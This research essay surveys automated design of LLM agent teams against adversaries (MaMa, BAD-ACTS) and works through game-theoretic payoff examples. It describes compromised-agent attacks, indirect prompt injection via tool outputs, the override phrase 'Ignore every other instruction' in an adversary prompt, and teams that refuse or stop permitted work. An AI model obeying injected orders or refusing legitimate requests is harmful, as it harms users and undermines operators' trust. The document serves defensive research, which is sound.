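# Safety-only and quality-aware adversaries in the design of robust AI agent systems

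## Agent designs, attacks on them, and what an adversary can be paid for

An agentic system consists of one or more language-model agents, their instructions, their tools and the rules for which agents can communicate with each other. People use these systems for tasks that take many steps and involve the outside world, such as writing and testing software or arranging a trip. Each model runs inside a harness, the changeable code and prompts that determine what the model sees, which tools it can call and which of its actions are checked. The survey *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as a model and a harness, and treats the organisation of the team as a separate component that can also change. Programs can now redesign a harness or a team without retraining the model, by proposing a system, testing it and revising it. Some of these programs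 include an attacker, whose reward may depend only on causing harm or also on how well the system does its task. Whether that choice changes the balance between safety and usefulness in the finished designs is an open question.

In a simple team of agents that books travel, a planner reads the traveller's request and divides up the work, a booking agent reserves hotels and buys tickets, and a mail agent writes to the hotels and sends the traveller a summary. Only the booking agent can spend money, and only the mail agent can send mail. This is a simplified version of a team that Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025) built for the BAD-ACTS test suite in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*. Splitting up the tools gives only a little protection, because the planner can still ask the mail agent to send a phishing mail.

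### Letting a program design the team

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) named automated design and divided it into three parts. The search space is the set of designs the program can express, the search algorithm determines how the program explores them, and the evaluation function scores each one. In the paper's own method, a language model writes every new agent as Python code. The model sees an archive of earlier designs with their scores, describes a new idea, codes it and criticises its own draft twice. The program runs the result on validation tasks, gives the model up to five chances to repair errors, adds the design and its score to the archive, and repeats the cycle. The resulting agents beat hand-designed ones, for example by 13.6 points out of 100 on a reading-comprehension test. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) summarises the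 cycle as sample, evaluate, iterate.

In October 2024, two months after Hu and colleagues' paper, *AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) kept the cycle but arranged the attempts in a tree. Each node holds a complete workflow and a record of which edits to it helped and which hurt, so the search can return to an old design and still use the results of earlier edits. The search picks the next workflow to edit at random from the best designs and the starting template, with a fifth of the probability spread evenly and the rest weighted towards high scores. On six benchmarks, the workflows beat the best earlier methods by 5.7% on average.

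For the travel team, such a program might add an agent that keeps a checklist, or rewrite the planner's instructions, and then retain whichever changes produce better trips. Hu and colleagues list safety among the things an evaluation function could cover, but in their experiments, as in AFlow's, the score measured task performance. If nobody attacks the team during the search, a step in which one agent approves another's mail takes time without raising the score, so the search will tend to drop it.

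### Why put an attacker in the loop

A fixed list of attacks is a poor test of a design's robustness. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, a benchmark for attacks on tool-using agents, warned that it is very easy to build a defence that stops any particular attack but is still not robust. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Under Fire*, similarly warn that a design search run for long enough against one family of attacks may produce a design that overfits to the benchmark. An adversary that adapts to each new design is meant to address this problem. Zong and colleagues trace the idea to image generators trained to fool a second network, in 2014, and to control policies trained under destabilising forces chosen by an opponent, in 2017. Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026), in *MaMa*, applied it to the automated design of agent teams.

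An adversary can reach a system by several routes, and a defence against one of them need not work against another.

- A compromised agent is a member of the team whose instructions the adversary has overwritten. A compromised planner can go on planning the trip while it asks the mail agent to send the traveller's contacts something nasty.
- Malicious text in tool outputs (the usual name is indirect prompt injection) leaves everybody's instructions alone. The adversary writes a hotel description that ends in an order to forward the traveller's card number, and the booking agent reads the order along with the room rates.
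- Harmful user prompts come in through the request. The adversary may slip a sentence into somebody else's request, or may be the user and ask for something the team ought to refuse. In the second case there may be no honest task left to complete, and "quality" then has to mean how well the system serves other, ordinary users.
- Physical disturbances belong to control tasks, where the "attack" is a force that pushes a robot or a car off its course. The travel team has no real counterpart to this.

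Success rates in BAD-ACTS varied widely with the method of attack. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in the travel environment, Nöther and colleagues got the harmful action they wanted in 90.5% of cases by corrupting an agent, in 69.4% by appending an instruction to the user's request, and in 19.3% by corrupting tool outputs. Part of the gap between the first two figures arises because they corrupted each agent in turn and counted the action as achieved if any attempt worked, which gave the compromised-agent attack several tries. The ranking also differs by model. With Mistral in the same environment, the appended instruction did slightly better than the corrupted agent (66.0% against 58.5%). Still, the compromised agent is a severe test and a plausible choice for designing against the worst case.

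### Four measurements

Clean quality is how well the system does its task when nobody attacks it. One can measure it for the travel team by running the team on twenty ordinary requests and rating the trips. In the MaMa experiment, a language model rates the trips from 1 to 5. A complete trip with every booking made and a detailed summary gets a 5, a good plan with missing tickets gets a 3, and a trip without a hotel can get a 1.

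Attacked quality is the same rating, measured during an attack. It still depends on whether, for example, the traveller got a hotel, even if the attacker controls the planner.

Worst-case safety is a design's safety score under the attack that lowers that score most. MaMa also rates safety from 1 to 5, where 5 means no real concerns, 4 means unrelated but harmless actions, 3 means spam or impersonation, and 1 means potential real-world harm. Evaluators estimate worst-case safety by rating the team under every attack they can devise and taking the lowest score. Nobody can try every attack, so a more inventive attacker could push the score below the measured worst case.

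Attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker achieves its harmful goal. If the goal is to get the traveller's card number mailed to a stranger, and the mail goes out in 6 of 40 attacked runs, the rate is 15%. Each run counts only as a success or a failure, so the rate doesn't measure severity, as the five-point scale does.

Published figures for quality under attack are not always comparable. In AgentDojo, Debenedetti and colleagues give credit for "utility under attack" only if the agent solves the user's task and the attack leaves no adversarial side effects. If the travel team books a perfect holiday but also sends a phishing email, that run scores zero. Wang and colleagues record task completion and attack success separately when deciding which attacks to keep, so the same run would count as both a completed task and a successful attack. AgentDojo's measure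 already partly measures safety, so it is awkward for studying a trade-off between safety and quality.

A safety figure on its own is even less informative, because an agent that does nothing is perfectly safe. Wang and colleagues reproduced CaMeL, a published defence, on a set of open-ended agent tasks using the small model GPT-4o-mini. None of 560 attacks succeeded, but the agent also completed none of the 60 ordinary tasks. Their starting harness completed 27 of those tasks, and 282 of the attacks on it succeeded.

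The standard way to consider safety and quality together is the Pareto frontier, the set of designs for which neither can be improved without lowering the other. *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agent harnesses, with functionality and security as the two objectives. Suppose a quick travel team scores 4.5 for clean quality and 2 for worst-case safety, a careful team scores 4 and 4, and a clumsy team scores 3.5 and 3. The clumsy team is off the frontier because the careful team beats it on both measures. The quick and careful teams are both on the frontier because the quick team has higher quality and the careful team is safer.

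An adversary's payoff might lead the search to a different point on the same frontier between safety and quality, which would only change the tradeoff. It might instead help the search find teams beyond the old frontier, which would be a gain. If safety and quality hardly conflict, the payoff might have no effect. Yu and colleagues report that better harnesses often improved both functionality and security on their secure-coding benchmarks.

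### Games between a designer and an adversary

In game-theoretic terms, the designer chooses the system and the adversary chooses the attack on it. In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. In a general-sum game, the payoffs need not be exact opposites, and there can be outcomes that both players dislike. *ARC* (2021), a paper on self-driving cars, makes the same distinction, calling games strictly competitive when the players' only objective is to beat each other and semi-competitive when they also have other objectives.

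In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits first, and the other sees the choice and responds. This roughly describes a company releasing an agent team that attackers then study. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) models control policies this way because their deployment is sequential, and Nöther and colleagues do the same for agent teams. A sensible leader picks the design that does best against the attacker's best response to it.

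A small example uses two travel teams. In the open team, the mail agent sends whatever the planner asks for. In the reviewed team, an extra agent must approve each mail and each booking. The adversary controls the planner and can either have spam sent to the traveller's contacts or flood the team with pointless change requests until the run hits its message limit. The numbers are invented but follow the rating scales above, and the designer's score is safety plus attacked quality.

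| Design | Attack | Safety | Attacked quality | Designer's score | Payoff, safety-only adversary | Payoff, fully opposed adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Spam | 3 | 4 | 7 | −3 | −7 |
| Open | Flood | 5 | 3 | 8 | −5 | −8 |
| Reviewed | Spam | 4 | 4 | 8 | −4 | −8 |
| Reviewed | Flood | 5 | 1 | 6 | −5 | −6 |

A safety-only adversary minimises safety and ignores task quality. It sends spam whichever team it meets, because flooding harms nobody. The designer foresees this and chooses the reviewed team, which leaves her with 8 instead of the 7 she would get with the open team. The game is general-sum, because once she has picked the reviewed team, she and the adversary both prefer spam to flooding, which would be impossible in a zero-sum game.

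A fully opposed adversary minimises the designer's whole score, including quality under attack. It still sends spam to the open team, but it floods the reviewed team, where every change request also needs approval, so the messages run out and no hotel gets booked. The designer would get 6 from the reviewed team and 7 from the open one, so she now chooses the open team, even though it is less safe in the worst case (3 against 4). These numbers are invented, and others would reverse the result or leave her choice unchanged, but the example shows that changing the adversary's payoff can change which design is best.

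Quality here must mean attacked quality. Once the designer has committed to a team, no attack can change its clean quality, so including clean quality in the adversary's objective would not change the adversary's behavior.

### Two adversaries that hold back

A quality-preserving adversary counts an attack as a success only if it does harm and the user's task is still completed. Wang and colleagues use this rule in their search for new attacks. They score the user's task and the attacker's goal separately, each as 1 if achieved and 0 if not, and keep an attack only if the product is 1. Such an adversary would never flood the travel team. It would choose spam against the open team, because the contacts would get unwanted advertisements while the traveller would still get a decent holiday and perhaps notice nothing. If a safety rating of 4 is too mild to count as harm, it has no successful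 attack against the reviewed team.

A regulated adversary is an opposed adversary that is also rewarded for restraint, such as using weaker disturbances. The design comes from *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019), where the adversary's reward has a competitive part, which grows as the driving policy does worse, and a cooperative part, which shrinks as the disturbance gets stronger. Early in training, the policy is so poor that weak disturbances upset it about as much as strong ones, so the adversary earns more by using weak ones. As the policy improves, weak disturbances stop working, and the adversary has to use stronger ones and give up some of the cooperative reward to do any damage.

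For the travel team, restraint could be a penalty of 0.1 for each message the compromised planner sends. If spam takes one message and flooding takes forty, the adversary's payoff against the reviewed team is −8.1 for spam and −10 for flooding. The adversary therefore sends spam, although flooding would hurt the designer more, and the designer goes back to choosing the reviewed team.

Adversaries differ mainly in which terms appear in their payoffs and with which sign, and the labels "quality-aware" and "general-sum" can hide these differences. A quality-aware adversary is any adversary whose payoff depends on task quality. This includes the fully opposed adversary, which plays a zero-sum game, as well as the quality-preserving and regulated adversaries, which do not. The fully opposed adversary gains when the trip goes wrong, while the quality-preserving adversary gains only when it goes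 right, so a finding about one is little evidence about the other. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses a general-sum design to detach the adversary from the driver's objective and aim it at safety-critical events, which makes it much closer to a safety-only adversary than to the one in the 2019 driving work.

### The question and the evidence

There seems to be no direct test of whether the choice between a safety-only and a quality-aware adversary in the loop affects the safety and usefulness of automatically designed agent systems. Such a test would run the same design search several times, changing only the adversary's payoff, and compare the finished systems. Nöther and colleagues, whose adversary is safety-only, leave the zero-sum version to future work.

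Their search and other searches over agent designs that protect task quality in some way are the most direct evidence. The algebra of the payoffs shows where a difference could arise at all. Work on training language models against attackers is less direct, because it changes the model and leaves the team of agents as it was. Robust reinforcement learning is more distant still, since its policies steer cars and simulated robots rather than read email, but researchers there have been varying the adversary's payoff since at least 2019. Studies of what attackers of agents aim for are the least direct, because they help show which adversary is realistic, and only through that which designs a search should produce.

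## An automated design experiment with a safety-only adversary

MaMa (Meta-Adversary-Meta-Agent) is a program that designs agent teams while a safety-only adversary attacks them. Nöther and colleagues presented it at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Their lay summary describes the finished teams as much safer than simple ones and equally capable, though the claim about capability refers to teams that are not under attack. The score that MaMa maximised did not count how well a team does its job during an attack.

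### What each player is paid for

MaMa describes a system by its agents, its tools, and a graph of which agents can message each other. Each agent has a name, a short description, a set of instructions and a list of tools. Earlier design programs wrote each system as free-form Python, and Nöther and colleagues found that such code often mixes up the definitions of agents and tools. That is a problem if an attacker is allowed to take over exactly one agent, because it must be clear which parts of the system belong to that agent.

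The adversary can overwrite the instructions of up to ε agents, and ε is 1 in most of the experiments. It can't touch the tools or the graph. Within those limits it looks for the attack with the lowest expected safety:

minimise E[ s(attacked run) ]

Here s is a safety score for a whole run, including every message and every tool call, and E is the average over tasks and over the randomness of the models. The designer moves first and knows that the adversary will respond in this way. Its objective is

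maximise E[ q(clean run) + η · s(attacked run) ]

where q is a quality score and η sets how much safety counts. The experiments use η = 1, so the designer would give up a point of clean quality for anything more than a point of safety under attack. Of the three invented travel teams in the previous section, the careful one scores 4 + 4 = 8 and the quick one 4.5 + 2 = 6.5. The quick team would win only if η were below 0.25.

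Neither formula includes quality under attack, so the designer's score does not fall when an attack ruins the trip. A travel team that shuts down at the first suspicious message, before booking a hotel, gets full marks for safety under attack and keeps its clean-quality score. The next section derives the consequences mathematically.

### How the search runs

MaMa consists of two loops, one inside the other. The inner loop attacks a single design:

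1. A language model playing the adversary reads the strongest attacks so far on this design, reasons about why they worked or failed, picks a harmful goal and writes new instructions for the agent it wants to take over.
2. The program checks the attack for errors, such as naming an agent that doesn't exist, and has them repaired.
3. It runs the corrupted team on a task, and a judge model scores the run for safety.
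4. It stores the attack with its score and starts again.

After 25 attacks, the loop returns the five that did the most damage. Nöther and colleagues chose 25 because further attempts used far more resources and rarely produced a more damaging attack.

The outer loop improves the design. It starts from an archive of simple teams that already have some common guardrails, such as giving each agent only the tools that its job needs. In each round the program draws one archived design at random, using AFlow's rule. If r_i is the combined quality and safety score of design i, and the archive holds n designs, the probability of drawing design i is

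P_i = λ/n + (1 − λ) · exp(γ(r_i − r_max)) / Σ_j exp(γ(r_j − r_max))

Here λ is the share of the probability spread evenly, and γ sets how strongly the rest favours high scores. If three designs score 8, 7 and 6, then with illustrative values of λ = 0.2 and γ = 1, their chances are about 60%, 26% and 14%.

The program then gives the designer model the chosen design, written feedback on its quality, and the five strongest attacks on it. It prompts the model to make a single change, such as rewriting one agent's instructions, adding or deleting an agent, changing the rule for who speaks next, or adding a few tools. The program runs the new design without an attacker, scores its quality, sends it through the inner loop, and adds everything to the archive. At the end, it returns the design with the highest sum of clean quality and safety under attack.

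A full search takes 25 rounds, or roughly 625 attacked runs. This took about two and a half days in the financial-newspaper environment and nearly five days in the software environment.

### The test environments

Most of the tests use BAD-ACTS, which Nöther and colleagues built the year before. It has five simulated settings, each with a different communication structure. In the travel agency, any agent can write to any other. The personal assistant has a central planner that assigns tasks, the financial newspaper has an editorial hierarchy, and the small software company routes every message through its chief executive. The fifth setting is a debate in which copies of one model speak in a fixed order. All the tools are simulated, so no phishing emails reach real people.

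The benchmark also contains 238 harmful actions for attackers to target, and another 699 for training attackers and defences. Llama-3 and GPT-4 proposed the 238 from a taxonomy of harms until each model had failed 30 times in a row to come up with something new, and the researchers inspected and edited every one. A program checks whether an attack has succeeded by looking for keywords in the relevant tool calls. This method agreed with human evaluation in 98% of 100 sampled runs, compared with 80% for a language-model judge, which tended to mark attacks as failures when they had succeeded in slightly different words.

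BAD-ACTS found that models with better output also tended to be easier to manipulate. A corrupted agent succeeded in 81.7% of cases with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 67.6% with the 8-billion one, and in 75.5% with GPT-4.1 and 62.4% with GPT-4o-mini. There were exceptions, such as Qwen3, a reasoning model, which had the lowest overall rate of the eight models (40.1%) but the highest in the travel agency (94.6%). MaMa keeps the model fixed and rearranges the team around it, so a trade-off between safety and quality across models need not appear there.

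Nöther and colleagues tested MaMa in six environments from BAD-ACTS and AgentDojo, and reported detailed results for the first four workplaces above. GPT-5.1 was the designer. Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters was the adversary, because other models refused, and Llama-3.3 with 70 billion parameters played the agents. Each run could contain at most 50 messages and tool calls, which keeps the designer from building overly complicated systems.

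The researchers compared the judge models' 1-to-5 ratings with their own on 50 episodes. They used a weighted Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and counts large disagreements much more than small ones. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement. The safety judge reached 0.88 and the quality judge 0.80. This is good agreement, but 50 episodes is a small sample for checking judges that score every run in the search.

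### How much safer the teams became

The starting teams were safe without an attack but became unsafe when the adversary attacked them, despite their guardrails. The last column gives the safety of the best MaMa team under the five strongest attacks against it.

| Environment | Starting team, no attack | Starting team, attacked | MaMa team, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel Planning | 4.89 | 1.66 | 3.81 |
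| Personal Assistant | 4.31 | 1.53 | 3.75 |
| Financial Article Writing | 4.29 | 2.46 | 4.26 |
| Code Generation | 4.65 | 3.20 | 4.63 |

On the travel scale, 1.66 lies between potential real-world harm and serious but avoidable problems, while 3.81 is close to unrelated but harmless actions. The newspaper and software company teams became about as safe under attack as their starting versions had been when not under attack.

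These figures probably make the worst case look a little better than it is. They are averages over five attacks, and an average can't be lower than the worst score. The attacker was also a mid-sized open model with 25 attempts, while the designer used a much stronger model.

Two further tests depend less on the judge and on the adversary's freedom to choose its own goal. In the first, the adversary had to get a specified agent to perform a specified harmful action, and a fixed rule determined whether it succeeded. The second, tool injection, replaced the compromised agent with malicious text in tool outputs. For comparison, Nöther and colleagues also tested the starting guardrails and Guardian Agents, a defence from their earlier paper. In Guardian Agents, an extra agent reads the messages between the others and ends the run if it detects malicious behaviour. The table gives attack success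 rates in per cent.

| Environment | Targeted: guardrails | Targeted: Guardian Agents | Targeted: MaMa | Tool injection: guardrails | Tool injection: Guardian Agents | Tool injection: MaMa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel Planning | 56.5 | 52.4 | 17.0 | 21.1 | 10.2 | 0.7 |
| Personal Assistant | 39.5 | 30.6 | 15.0 | 46.3 | 29.9 | 24.5 |
| Financial Article Writing | 9.0 | 5.6 | 5.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
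| Code Generation | 46.7 | 44.8 | 24.8 | 10.3 | 9.4 | 9.7 |

The travel team improved most. At the newspaper, MaMa's lead over Guardian Agents in the targeted test was far smaller than the variation between repeated evaluations. Tool injection never worked against any defence at the newspaper, because the agents call their tools only at the end of a run. In Code Generation, MaMa did no better against tool injection than the other defences. The best result there, 7.9%, came from telling the agents to treat everything between certain markers as data and ignore any orders in it.

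Still, the search never included tool injection, so overfitting can't easily explain the drop from 21.1% to 0.7% against that attack. This result supports designing against a compromised agent in the expectation that weaker attacks will also fail.

The researchers also changed the models after the search had finished. With Gemma3, an open model of about the same size, as the attacker, safety ranged from 3.86 to 4.26 across the four environments. With the original attacker, Qwen3, and GPT-5-mini as the agents, it ranged from 3.90 to 4.66. Nöther and colleagues conclude that stronger agents make better use of the defences, but the evidence is mixed. Switching the agents to GPT-5-mini raised the personal assistant's safety from 3.75 to 4.60 against Qwen3. Against Gemma3, the same switch lowered the travel agency's safety from 4.13 to 3.73 and left the personal assistant's at 3.86. Testing an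 attacker much more capable than the original would have been more informative, but none of these tests did so.

Most of the teams also stayed safe when the adversary controlled two or three agents, although the search had prepared them for only one. With more than three, safety fell steeply in many cases, and by then the adversary often controlled more than half of the team.

### What the designs look like, and why they were cheap

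In one simplified example from the search, the planner could send unfiltered orders to the agents that carry out actions. The designer added a safety agent to check what the planner sends. Attacks through the planner stopped working, so the adversary had to corrupt the action-taking agents directly, which did less damage.

The finished teams often need three agents for one action: one to request it, one to prepare it, for example by drafting an email, and one to approve it. A single corrupted agent can then do little without fooling the others. In a post about the work, Nöther describes this as separating planning, execution and approval, and lists it alongside requiring several agents to agree before anything happens. Some teams also watch for failures after the fact. If spam gets past the approver, other agents send messages apologising for it.

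This checking had little effect on clean quality. According to Nöther and colleagues, quality stayed about the same as the starting team's in the travel agency and rose in the other three environments. They also ran the search without the adversary, optimising quality alone. MaMa's teams were close in quality to the teams from that search in every environment, and in some cases better.

Luck is part of the reason a search with two goals could beat a search with one on the goal they share, because 25 rounds of trial and error won't find the best possible team. Some of MaMa's additions also serve both goals. The designer invented a "Checklist Agent" that tracks finished jobs, and an agent that reads a draft for signs of sabotage may well notice that a hotel is missing.

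Another reason is that the quality judge scores only the trip, the article or the code, not the time, computing or money used to produce it. Approval requires extra messages, but these don't lower the score unless the team reaches the 50-message limit. In a clean run, the approver has nothing to object to and the work goes through. A company that pays for every message might find the same design expensive.

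Each point on the plotted quality and safety curves shows the best value reached by that round, so the curves can't fall even if the newest design is worse than earlier ones.

Guardian Agents produced a similar result earlier. In the BAD-ACTS paper, Nöther and colleagues found that adding a guardian reduced attack success by 55% with the larger Llama model and by 27% with GPT-4.1. Average clean quality was 3.67 with the guardian and 3.56 without it, a difference they did not consider significant. However, the guardian works by stopping the run, which it has no reason to do in a clean run. When it detects an attack, the user gets no finished trip, and clean quality doesn't measure this loss.

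Three-agent approval has a weakness similar to that of the invented reviewed team. A corrupted approver could reject every hotel booking until the messages run out. MaMa's adversary would discard that attack as harmless, so the search gives the designer little reason to prepare for it.

The BAD-ACTS results suggest that such attacks can be easy. The benchmark's taxonomy counts refusing the user's request without good reason as a harm, under denial of service, and a corrupted agent caused such refusals in 96.3% of cases with both the larger Llama model and GPT-4.1. Those teams had not been through MaMa, so the figure doesn't measure how well MaMa's designs would resist the attack. MaMa's list of unsafe acts for the travel adversary leaves out unjustified refusals, so the line between safety and quality depends partly on who writes the list of harms.

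### Searching against two or three compromised agents

The loss of quality that came with safety was not small in every setting. Nöther and colleagues also ran the search with an adversary that controlled one, two or three agents during the design phase. In the Personal Assistant environment, quality fell from 3.4 to 1.5 as the adversary controlled more agents. At 1.5, the assistant leaves most of its assignments undone.

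MaMa's selection rule helps to explain how it could return such a team. With η = 1, the rule picks the design with the highest sum of quality and safety. Safety can't exceed 5, so a design with a quality of 1.5 has a total of at most 6.5. If the reported scores match those the search used, any archived design with a quality of 3.4 must have had a safety score of 3.1 or less, or MaMa would have returned it instead. Against several corrupted agents, the search apparently found no assistant that was both useful and safe, so MaMa returned a safer design instead of a more useful one.

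In Code Generation, safety fell when the search faced more corrupted agents. Nöther and colleagues do not state how strong an attack they used to measure safety, and the interpretation depends on it. If they tested each team against as many corrupted agents as its search had used, lower safety is expected because the test got harder. If they tested every team against one corrupted agent, then preparing for a stronger adversary produced a worse design even against a weak one. That would be a failure of the search, since a team that withstands two corrupted agents should also withstand one.

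The published designer's prompt for Code Generation lists the travel agency's safety criteria, which cover booked activities, restaurants and spam, while the safety judge for the same environment checks for malicious code and deleted files. This mismatch may have played a part, because if the experiments used the prompt as printed, the designer had to work out the real criteria from the attacks and their scores. The good results with one compromised agent suggest that it mostly succeeded.

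The Personal Assistant result is the clearest sign in the MaMa experiments of a conflict between safety and usefulness. The adversary's payoff still depended only on safety, but the adversary had more power. A later comparison between kinds of adversary would therefore have to hold the number of compromised agents fixed, or the effect of a stronger adversary could be mistaken for the effect of a different payoff.

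### How far quality was left out

The travel adversary's prompt includes the words "your goal is not to influence the quality of the plan", and the newspaper adversary's prompt has an equivalent line about the article. The prompts for the other two environments have no such line, but all four include the rule that only safety counts towards the adversary's rating.

Attacks can still damage quality. The adversary's prompt states that a corrupted agent may keep prioritizing its original task, and recommends phrases such as "Ignore every other instruction" to prevent this. A planner given that instruction probably won't produce a good trip plan. In the BAD-ACTS experiments, the corrupted agent had to keep playing its normal role while it manipulated the other agents, so those attacks were more likely to leave the work intact. Neither attacker's success measure includes quality, but the two kinds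 of attack may reduce it by very different amounts.

The safety and quality scales overlap. MaMa's travel safety judge deducts points for unrelated tickets and for activities that violate the user's restrictions, and the quality judge considers whether the hotel is in a safe part of town. A safety-only adversary can therefore be rewarded for making the trip worse, as long as it does so in a way that the safety judge penalizes.

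The separation is even looser for the designer. The formula counts quality only in clean runs, but the designer's prompt says that its rating will depend on "the performance and safety when under attack by an adversary". The designer also receives feedback on how the system did during the attacks. GPT-5.1 may therefore have tried to keep the team working under attack, although the program did not count this when it ranked the designs.

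Perhaps for this reason, attacked quality improved. Nöther and colleagues report that the new teams generally did their tasks better under attack than the starting teams did, though still worse than without an attack. So a search with a safety-only adversary can raise attacked quality as a by-product. For example, a team that stops a corrupted planner from taking over the conversation has more messages left for booking hotels. But these attacks were aimed at safety, and a team that keeps working through them might not do so against an adversary that tried to stop the work.

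An appendix also varies the weights on safety and quality after the search has ended, in effect identifying which archived design would have won under a different η. This takes little compute and covers several points on the frontier, but it can only choose among teams that the search built while rewarding the two goals equally. A search that used other weights from the start would have drawn different designs from the archive and developed them further. Reweighting also doesn't change the attacks, which all came from an adversary optimizing for low safety.

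Nöther and colleagues leave to future work a zero-sum version in which quality counts for both players. The program would need few changes to run it. It already records average quality in attacked runs, so the inner loop could rank attacks by safety plus attacked quality, and the outer loop could give the designer the same sum. The adversary would then keep the attack in which the approver refuses everything, and the designer would find it among the five strongest attacks in the next round.

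## What changes in the mathematics when the adversary's payoff includes quality

A zero-sum version of MaMa could count either clean quality or attacked quality. Only counting attacked quality can change which attacks the adversary chooses, and thereby change which team the designer prefers.

### Why clean quality makes no difference

Q(d) is the clean quality of design d, and q(d, a) and s(d, a) are its quality and safety under attack a, each averaged over tasks and runs. MaMa's designer maximises Q(d) + η · s(d, a), while its adversary minimises s(d, a).

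These aims are not exact opposites, and Nöther and colleagues do not claim that the game is zero-sum. But it follows from their formulas that it is zero-sum in effect. Since no attack can change Q(d) and η is positive, the attack with the lowest s(d, a) also has the lowest Q(d) + η · s(d, a). Suppose a team has a clean quality of 4, and two attacks would leave its safety at 2 and 3. With η = 1, an adversary that minimises safety compares 2 with 3, and an adversary that minimises the designer's whole score compares 6 with 7. Both choose the same attack. A designer who foresees this solves

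maximise over d: [ minimum over a of Q(d) + η · s(d, a) ]

which is the problem she would face in a zero-sum game. The same argument works for any score that combines clean quality with safety, as long as the score rises with safety.

This result has a general version in game theory. *Simple Characterizations of Potential Games and Zero-sum Games* (2016) calls a payoff term "passive" if it does not depend on the player's own strategy. Two games that differ only by passive terms have the same best responses and Nash equilibria, the outcomes in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Clean quality is passive for the adversary. In a Stackelberg game, however, adding a passive term is safe only for the follower's payoff. If the designer, who leads, received a bonus that depended only on the attack, she would have a reason to pick designs that attract attacks with a high bonus.

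Moulin and Vial (1978) proved a formal test for games that are zero-sum in effect. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) applies it to security games, a class of models used to plan police patrols at Los Angeles airport. The test puts the designer's payoffs in a matrix A and the adversary's in a matrix B, with a row for each design and a column for each attack. A game passes if there are positive numbers u and v for which uA + vB is the sum of a matrix with identical columns and a matrix with identical rows. For MaMa, u = 1 and v = η work, because the safety terms cancel and leave Q(d), which is the same in every column. Security games don't pass in general. In the paper's counterexample, the attacker finds three targets equally attractive, but the defender gains more from catching him at some of them than at others.

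Rerunning MaMa with an adversary that minimised clean quality plus safety would change the results only through chance or prompt wording. If attacked quality enters the designer's score but the adversary still ignores it, the game is truly general-sum, like the earlier travel game with spam and flooding.

### Four designs and three attacks

Suppose the designer can choose among four travel teams. A is open, with few checks. B has an approval chain for mail and bookings. C is locked down, with most of its tools removed. D is redundant, so a second agent can take over any job, but this also means more agents can spend money and send mail.

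The adversary has three attacks. Harm does as much damage as possible and neglects the trip, disruption stops the work, and covert harm does slightly less damage while the trip goes ahead. The numbers are invented. Each attack column gives quality first, then safety.

| Design | Clean quality | Harm | Disruption | Covert harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, open | 4.5 | 3.0, 1.5 | 1.0, 4.5 | 4.5, 2.0 |
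| B, approval chain | 4.0 | 3.0, 3.5 | 1.0, 4.5 | 4.0, 3.7 |
| C, locked down | 2.5 | 2.5, 4.5 | 2.0, 4.8 | 2.5, 4.6 |
| D, redundant | 4.2 | 3.6, 2.4 | 3.0, 4.5 | 4.2, 2.6 |

MaMa's rule with η = 1 adds a team's clean quality to its worst-case safety. The safety-only adversary uses harm against every team because harm leaves the lowest safety score in each row. The designer's totals are 4.5 + 1.5 = 6.0 for A, 7.5 for B, 7.0 for C and 6.6 for D, so she picks B.

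If the designer scores attacked quality plus safety, a fully opposed adversary minimises that sum. Against B, harm leaves 3.0 + 3.5 = 6.5, disruption leaves 1.0 + 4.5 = 5.5, and covert harm leaves 7.7, so the adversary chooses disruption. It also disrupts C, but uses harm against A and D. The totals are 4.5 for A, 5.5 for B, 6.8 for C and 6.0 for D, so the designer picks C, the locked-down team, which does so little that an attack can't take much away. For the same reason, a score that omits clean quality (quality when there is no attack) can favour a system that refuses every request. Here, the score leaves out ordinary days, when B's trips are 1.5 points better than C's.

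Adding clean quality back in changes the designer's choice but not the attacks. A now scores 4.5 + 4.5 = 9.0, B 9.5, C 9.3 and D 10.2, so the designer picks D, whose worst-case safety is only 2.4.

Modeling a quality-preserving adversary requires defining when an attack preserves the task. Suppose an attack qualifies if it leaves quality at most 0.5 below its clean level. Only covert harm then qualifies against A, B and D, but all three attacks qualify against C, whose clean quality is so low that even disruption reduces it by only 0.5. The adversary picks the qualifying attack that does the most harm, which leaves clean quality plus safety at 6.5 for A, 7.7 for B, 7.0 for C and 6.8 for D, so the designer again chooses B.

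The adversary became fully opposed and the designer's score changed at the same time, so either change could have moved the choice from B to C. The next table separates the two changes.

| Designer's score | Choice against a safety-only adversary | Choice against a fully opposed adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Clean quality + safety | B (7.5) | B (7.5) |
| Attacked quality + safety | C (7.0) | C (6.8) |
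| Clean quality + attacked quality + safety | B (10.5) | D (10.2) |

The top row shows the equivalence result. In the middle row, the designer picks C against either adversary, so the move from B to C comes entirely from the change in how she scores systems. The adversary's payoff changes her choice only in the bottom row. Switching MaMa to a zero-sum game on attacked quality would change both the designer's score and the adversary's payoff. Separating their effects would require a third search with the new score and the old adversary.

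The bottom row also shows how much the designer loses by guessing wrong about the attacker. If she builds D and the real attacker cares only about harm, she gets 10.2 when B would have given her 10.5. If she builds B and the real attacker is fully opposed, she gets 9.5 when D would have given her 10.2. Wrongly preparing for the fully opposed adversary therefore lowers the total by less, 0.3 rather than 0.7. The main argument for assuming a fully opposed adversary is that the designer gets at least the resulting total whatever the attacker wants. But this guarantee covers only the total, and under the most harmful attack D is 1.1 points less safe than B.

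How often attacks happen can matter too. Suppose a share p of runs are under attack and the designer weights the two kinds of quality accordingly. She gives safety its full weight, because one serious harm can outweigh many spoiled trips. Her score is then

(1 − p) · Q(d) + p · q(d, a) + s(d, a)

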